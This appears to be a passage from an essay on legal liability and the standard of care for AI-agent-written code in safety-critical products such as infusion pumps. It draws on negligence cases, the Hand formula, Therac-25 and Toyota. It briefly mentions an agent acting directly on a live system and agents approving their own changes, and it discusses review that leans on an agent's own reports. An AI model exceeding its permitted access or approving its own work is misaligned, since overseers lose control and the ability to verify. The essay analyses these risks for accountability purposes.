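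Suppose agent-written code caused ten recalls last year, and manufacturers mention an agent in one in twenty such recall notices. The chance that none of the ten notices mentions an agent is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so a search of the notices would probably find nothing even though ten such recalls had happened.

There may also have been too little time for recalls to appear. Coding agents became common only in 2025, and a new medical device or car can take years to reach the market. Some faults, like the pump's, could go unnoticed for months. Companies may also settle claims confidentially. The absence of recalls is some evidence against a sudden wave of obvious failures, but it can't show whether agent-written code fails more or less often than code written by people.

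### What a survey of outages measures

Survey results are much more alarming. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a July and August 2026 survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and British companies that develop mission-critical software. In the previous six months, 81% had seen an outage or other incident in live software that they linked to AI coding tools.

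Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned the survey and benefits if companies worry about bugs. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted it, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). An outside firm can make the sampling and questions fairer, but the survey can't establish what caused each incident because respondents reported their own judgements and nobody examined the code.

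Another result from the same survey gives reason to doubt those judgements. AI hallucinations had led 93% of the companies to misdiagnose the cause of a fault. If companies use AI to investigate failures and it often misleads them, they may blame AI-written code for failures it didn't cause or overlook failures it did cause.

Large companies are also likely to have at least one incident because they make so many changes. Suppose a company releases 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months and each has a 1 in 600 chance of causing an outage. The chance of at least one outage is 1 − (599/600)^1000, or about 81%. Human-written code with the same failure rate could produce the same figure, so the survey needed to compare the two.

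The survey may be more useful as evidence of how difficult debugging has become. Leaders said that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code, and that 35% of AI-generated code reached live use before the team fully understood it. These figures are also managers' estimates, but they give an integrator reason to measure how long its own staff take to explain a fault in agent-written code.

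### What reporting rules would have to ask

To calculate a failure rate, a regulator needs to know how many changes failed and how many the company released. Incident reports can supply only the first number. For each failure, a useful form would ask:

- whether an agent wrote the faulty code, acted on a live system or gave advice that a person followed
- which model version it was, and what a person changed afterwards
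- which checks the fault passed
- what harm or near miss followed
- which records establish all this, and who examined them

Manufacturers would also have to report how many agent-written and human-written changes they released in each safety class, including changes to products that never failed. Mixed changes need their own category, or companies will count them whichever way looks better. Hours of use matter too, because a fault has more chances to appear in a pump that runs all day than in one that sits in a cupboard.

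Fault counts can mislead without the total number of changes released. Suppose manufacturers release 8,000 agent-written changes and 2,000 human-written ones, and investigators trace 12 serious faults to the first group and 5 to the second. Agents wrote the code behind 71% of the faults (12 of 17), but their rate is 1.5 per 1,000 changes (12 ÷ 8,000), compared with 2.5 per 1,000 for people (5 ÷ 2,000).

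That wouldn't prove that agents write safer code. Companies may give people the harder tasks, so the comparison has to stay within one safety class and one kind of work. With so few faults, chance could also produce the difference.

Injuries are rarer still, so a single company's figures will never be enough. If 10,000 agent-written changes led to no injuries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Regulators would have to pool data from many manufacturers that use the same definitions.

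They would also have to make honest reporting less risky. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses for the FAA since 1976, and pilots who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. A similar system for software could collect cases in which a reviewer or a bench test stopped a dangerous change before release, which recall databases don't include.

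## How to judge whether the integrator took enough care

An investigation can show how the faulty rounding reached the ward, but somebody still has to decide whether the pump maker was careless. In the EU, the family can claim compensation from the company without proving carelessness. Carelessness still matters in many American lawsuits, in claims against contractors or agent providers that the product rules may not cover, and when an employer decides whom to blame.

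### What a negligence claim has to show

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by falling below the standard of care (the diligence the law expects of a reasonable person in the same position), and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates. A company that makes infusion pumps clearly owes a duty to patients, and a lasting injury is clearly that kind of harm, so the two sides would argue mainly about breach and causation.

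Under the usual test for causation, even a careless company can avoid liability if the harm would probably have happened anyway. Suppose the pump maker skipped a second review that had a 40% chance of catching the rounding error. The review would probably have missed the fault, so the family is unlikely to win on that omission alone. The missing bench test is a stronger argument, because trying a limit of 0.16 would almost certainly have revealed the fault.

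Courts consider what the rest of an industry does, but they don't have to accept it as good enough. The classic American case concerns two tugs that lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Radio forecasts would have sent the tugs to shelter, but the only receivers on board belonged to the captains and didn't work. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held the tugs liable anyway. He reasoned that radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting them.

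By the same reasoning, a pump maker can't excuse a quick review of dosing code by showing that its competitors do the same. If a few of them test every change against limits for newborns, a court can ask why the others didn't. The company would also struggle to argue that the trade considers nobody responsible for agent-written code, since Ververs and colleagues found that developers still think accountability rests with humans.

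Courts treat published standards in much the same way. Koopman (2014) points out in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* that US carmakers didn't have to follow the MISRA guidelines, but the guidelines were available to any company that wanted them. A jury can consider a company's decision not to use them. Following a standard is good evidence of care, but it isn't conclusive. Communications of the ACM's *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* gives the example of a home inspector who follows the industry's checklist, which a jury then finds deficient. The pump maker would be in a weaker position than the inspector, because it had not done the boundary-value checks that IEC 62304 already called for.

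### Why courts don't judge programmers like doctors

In a malpractice case, the jury decides whether the doctor followed practices that other doctors accept, and can't substitute its own view of what was reasonable. According to the same article, every American court that has considered the question has refused to give software developers this professional status. In the leading case, *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), the judge listed features that distinguish a profession from a business, including a licence to practise, a system for disciplining members and a duty to put social responsibility before money.

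The article argues that this list dates from early twentieth-century sociologists' attempts to describe "gentlemanly" occupations, and proposes a different test. Under this test, an occupation is a profession if bad outcomes are inevitable, they result from real uncertainty in the field, and society needs the work anyway. Medicine meets the test, but electrical work doesn't because electricians largely agree on how to prevent fires. The article groups software with medicine because any complex program contains undetected faults, and once someone finds one, it is easy to call the programmer careless.

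For agent-written code, this change could protect developers who take too little care. It would make customary practice decisive, and developers have had less than two years to form customs for supervising mainstream coding agents. If most of them approve agents' changes after a quick look, a jury might have to accept that as adequate. The new test would probably make little difference in the pump case, because competent engineers agree that a limit that falls between two motor steps should be tested.

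Sharma (2025) argues that a new standard of care would do little to reform AI development unless AI engineers also had self-governing institutions and a different culture. Licensing has progressed slowly in software generally. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, predicted that further accidents would make certification of software engineers inevitable. The council of US engineering licensing boards introduced a software exam in 2013 but dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it.

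### The Hand formula

Hand later expressed reasonable care as a formula. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker's propeller and sank. Nearby tugs could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had left 21 hours before she broke loose, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) wrote that liability depends on whether *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. A coding agent can use the same comparison to decide whether a question is worth asking.

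Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so *P* should be how much the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Suppose one more independent check of the pump change costs €4,000, and the harm it might prevent would cost €10 million.

| The check lowers the chance of harm by | Expected saving | Does the company owe the check? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.001 × €10,000,000 = €10,000 | Yes, because €4,000 is less than €10,000 |
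| 0.001 percentage points | 0.00001 × €10,000,000 = €100 | No, because €4,000 is more than €100 |

The number of checks is a poor measure of care, because checks that cost the same can reduce risk by very different amounts. Suppose the company's existing checks leave a 0.2% chance of harm. An engineer who knows newborn care and catches half of the remaining dangerous faults would lower that chance by 0.1 percentage points. For the same money, a second AI reviewer that has the same blind spots as the first and catches only one in 200 of those faults would lower it by 0.001 points.

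The formula needs a probability that nobody has measured for agent-written code, so a company can choose a figure low enough to excuse itself. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls the formula too utilitarian. It warns against trusting AI developers to predict benefits accurately when their lawyers will say the harm was impossible to predict. Working out the break-even point helps a little, because an engineer can judge it more easily than an isolated probability. For example, a €4,000 check is worth its cost if it prevents at least one €10 million harm in 2,500 changes.

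The answer also depends on what the company counts as one decision. Lowering the risk by 0.001 points doesn't justify spending €4,000 on a single change. But if one €4,000 bench test covers an update with 300 such changes, it could lower the total risk by about 0.3 points, which is worth €30,000. A company that considers only one change at a time could conclude that no check is worth its cost.

The formula also doesn't account for who bears the cost and who bears the risk. The pump maker saves €4,000 by skipping the check, while the baby, who had no say, bears the risk of injury. If *L* includes only what the company would have to pay, it may leave out much of the harm to the family.

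Hand offered the algebra as an illustration, and he recognised that a precaution can be too much to expect of a person, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He still held the barge's owner responsible for having nobody aboard during working hours. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking, and two other companies shared the rest.

### Two cases about code that people wrote

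Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. *Therac-25 software development and design* describes software that one person wrote over several years with very little documentation. AECL's quality manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when questioned said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

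The programmer left AECL in 1986. In one lawsuit, the employees whom lawyers questioned knew nothing about his education or experience, and the case settled before the lawyers could question him. Katie Yarborough, the first patient injured, sued AECL and the hospital, and according to CCNR's *Fatal Dose*, her case settled once her lawyer demanded to question AECL's staff under oath. A human author can therefore be as hard to question as an agent whose session has closed. Because both cases settled, neither produced a ruling on how much care AECL should have taken.

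Leveson and Turner argue that blaming the Therac-25 accidents on a software error is misleading. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained one of the same errors, but its hardware interlocks, physical devices that block an unsafe action, limited the consequences. They report that AECL's eventual repairs to the Therac-25 included an independent hardware circuit to stop an overdose. They also advise companies to record the reasons for design decisions so that nobody undoes those decisions by accident, as happened with the pump's rounding.

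In *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma jury heard detailed evidence about how Toyota wrote its code. A 2005 Camry had sped off a highway exit and hit an embankment, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota said Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Her lawyers pointed to a 150-foot skid mark as evidence that she had been braking.

Koopman and another software expert, Michael Barr, testified for the plaintiffs. Koopman describes a throttle routine 1,300 lines long with no plan for testing it on its own. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a critic of Toyota, quotes testimony that the company "did not reach the level of accepted practice". The experts said that Toyota's programmers had often broken the company's own coding rules and that the company had no peer review of the code. It also hadn't checked the source code of a second processor supplied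 by Denso. An integrator that accepts agent-written code from a supplier without checking it could face the same criticism.

The jury found the software defective. It also found that Toyota had acted in "reckless disregard" of others' rights, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Beasley Allen. In Oklahoma that finding allows punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant (Horvitz & Levy's *Oklahoma jury hits Toyota with $3 million in compensatory damages* (2013)). Toyota settled before the jury could set them. A state cap would have limited the total to $6 million (the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013)).

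The plaintiffs' evidence on causation was more open to dispute than their evidence on care. NASA had earlier examined Toyota's throttle system and found no fault that explained such accidents, though it had limited time and information. Barr believed that a software task controlling the throttle had stopped running. A 2016 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine called this theory "not credible". The article describes a safeguard on the second processor designed to cut the throttle about a fifth of a second after the driver next pressed or released the brake. Koopman argues that the safeguard might not have worked if the driver already had her foot on the brake and never lifted it completely. Neither source was disinterested, since Koopman had testified for the plaintiffs and carmakers later hired the article's author.

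### Four views of who should answer

In the Cambridge lecture *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) tells engineers "You are the moral agent" and argues that anyone who uses AI-written code they don't understand fails in their duty of competence. On the strict version of this view, whoever merges a change answers for every line. The best argument for it is that this person can still stop the change, and people easily skip a check that nobody in particular is responsible for.

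In the ploeh blog post *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?*, Seemann similarly predicts that developers will take the blame, because managers will say developers were paid to know the technology and AI companies will say they never intended unsupervised use. His example is James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over the company's emissions scandal. The parallel is weak because Liang took part in a deliberate fraud, while the pump's reviewer only missed an error. If the reviewer was negligent, her employer would normally pay.

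Others hold the company responsible because it decides how many agents to run, how many reviewers to employ and what targets to set. Leveson and Turner trace most accidents with complex technology to a mixture of causes that includes management, which supports this view. A company also can't shift responsibility to its software. Khachaturov cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The main objection is that reviewers may read less carefully if only the company is held responsible. But the company can pay for the harm and repair the product while a named reviewer still has to explain what she checked.

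The case for making agent providers share liability is that they are best placed to reduce errors. If a model tends to round the wrong way, the provider can correct it for every customer, whereas each customer has to catch the error separately. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", which would judge providers partly by whether they built in safeguards such as points where the agent must ask for confirmation and logs of when it departed from its instructions. Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) would for now hold people who build AI models strictly liable, partly because society doesn't yet depend on AI as it does on other software. That reason is weaker now that agents write much of the software companies ship.

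A provider can argue that a skilled engineer was supposed to check the code. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* describes American cases in which a professional standing between the manufacturer and the injured person broke the chain of causation. Treude found that providers' contracts also leave the checking to the user. This defence is less convincing if the provider also sells an agent that approves changes.

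A fourth proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it follows an approved process. *Tort Liability for Software Developers* (2009) quotes a US government review that suggested "reduced liability in exchange for improved security". The rule's appeal is certainty, since a company can budget for a list of required checks more easily than for a jury's judgment in hindsight. But Leveson and Turner warn that companies may limit their safety work once they feel that following a standard has fulfilled their responsibilities. Nobody has yet shown, also, which process is good enough for agent-written code. A narrower rule could protect a careful company from punitive damages but still make it compensate the family.

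### The responsibility gap, the crumple zone and ritual review

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". As Farrag and Saber summarise it, the operator of a system can't fully predict its behaviour, so the conditions for holding a person responsible aren't met, and the machine can't bear responsibility either. This is only a limited problem for the view that whoever merges the code answers for it. Nobody could predict what the agent would write, but the finished routine is fixed text that people can read and test before release. The problem is greater when an agent acts directly on a live system, as Replit's did.

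A stronger objection to that view is Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest a failure takes the blame. Khachaturov calls this person a "liability sponge" for errors they were statistically unlikely to catch. One reply is that the pump's reviewer had some control because she could refuse to approve the change. This reply is fair only if refusing would have blocked the merge and her employer wouldn't have punished her for it.

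Romanchuk and Bondar argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) that with enough agents, even a conscientious reviewer loses that control. They use the term "ritual review" for approving or rejecting a change without basing the decision on an understanding of it. A responsibility vacuum exists when nobody has both the authority to approve a change and the capacity to understand it. Let *G* be the number of changes that need approval each day and *H* the number that reviewers can properly check. In the earlier example of a pump maker with four reviewers, *G* was 12 and *H* was 8.

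Romanchuk and Bondar claim that once *G* exceeds *H* by some margin, review stops working altogether instead of getting gradually worse. Adding automated tests makes this happen sooner, they argue, because busy reviewers look at the test results instead of the code. After a failure, the reviewer points to the tests and the tests lead back to the agent's own report, without anyone having understood the change. They see three options:

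- slow the agents down
- make someone responsible for whole batches or systems
- let the automated system approve changes, and make the organisation liable for the results

Romanchuk and Bondar present no data, and the best available figures support only part of their argument. At the customer-support company, the number of commented reviews per reviewer stayed about level while silent approvals nearly doubled. That fits a fixed capacity for careful review, but it doesn't show a sudden collapse. Extra tests can also prevent injuries even if they leave reviewers with a poorer understanding of the code. A pump maker can undo a merge until it sends the update to hospitals, although Romanchuk and Bondar count merges as irreversible. The maker therefore has a second chance to make sure that whoever authorises the release understands its dosing changes.

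### Whether anyone can owe a duty they have no time to perform

No one can reasonably expect the pump's reviewers to check twelve changes properly in the time that eight require. They can still decline to approve code they haven't understood, which needs no extra time but may take courage if a manager is waiting for the release.

The company has a much weaker excuse, because it chose the number of agents and reviewers. Courts don't usually lower the standard of care for someone who takes on a dangerous activity without the means to do it safely. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), for example, the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one.

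The shortage may also be cheap to fix. Four more 45-minute reviews a day would take three hours. At €80 an hour, they would cost €240, or €60 for each change. By the Hand formula, each review is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a €10 million harm by more than 0.0006 percentage points, or about one in 167,000. If the company can't find enough qualified reviewers, it can run fewer agents. So the company still has a duty to have dosing code properly checked.

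AI reviewers could take over some of the review. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) propose in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* that people supervise AI agents during review and keep control of key decisions. For dosing code, a person would still have to examine the code and test results, because approving an AI's summary would be another form of ritual review.

### How much care to take, by severity of harm

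The list below calls for more care as the possible harm grows, as the safety standards do. Each level includes the steps above it. "Law" means a legal duty in at least the EU or the United States, and "standards" means published engineering standards. "Evidence" means that a study or accident supports the step, and "argument" means that nobody has properly tested the step. A court could still find that a company had a duty to take a step supported only by argument, as the court did with the tug owners.

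| Worst likely result of a fault | What the integrator should do | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience or lost money | Evaluate the agent's output before using it | Law, where the provider's contract requires it |
| | Stop agents from approving their own changes | Argument |
| | Name a person who answers for each merge and can refuse it | Argument, with some evidence that accountable people check more |
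| Minor injury | Analyse the hazards and control the risks | Law for medical devices; standards in other fields |
| | Link each change to a requirement and verify it | Standards |
| | Write safety rules, and the reasons for them, where the agent will find them | Evidence: agents seldom followed rules that nobody had given them |
| Serious injury or death | Test values at and between the limits | Standards |
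| | Add a safeguard that works even if the code is wrong | Standards; evidence from the Therac-20 |
| | Have someone who hasn't seen the code work out the expected test results | Argument |
| | Combine checks that tend to miss different faults | Evidence that reviewers' misses overlap; argument for the remedy |
| | Limit agents' output to what reviewers can check | Evidence that careful review doesn't keep up with volume; argument for the remedy |
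| | Require suppliers to disclose and check agent-written code | Argument, though the law makes the manufacturer liable for the parts it buys |
| | Keep a signed record of what each person checked | Argument |
| | Report serious injuries to the regulator on time | Law for medical devices |
| Many deaths, as in an airliner crash | Show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome, and have someone independent verify the most critical work | Standards |
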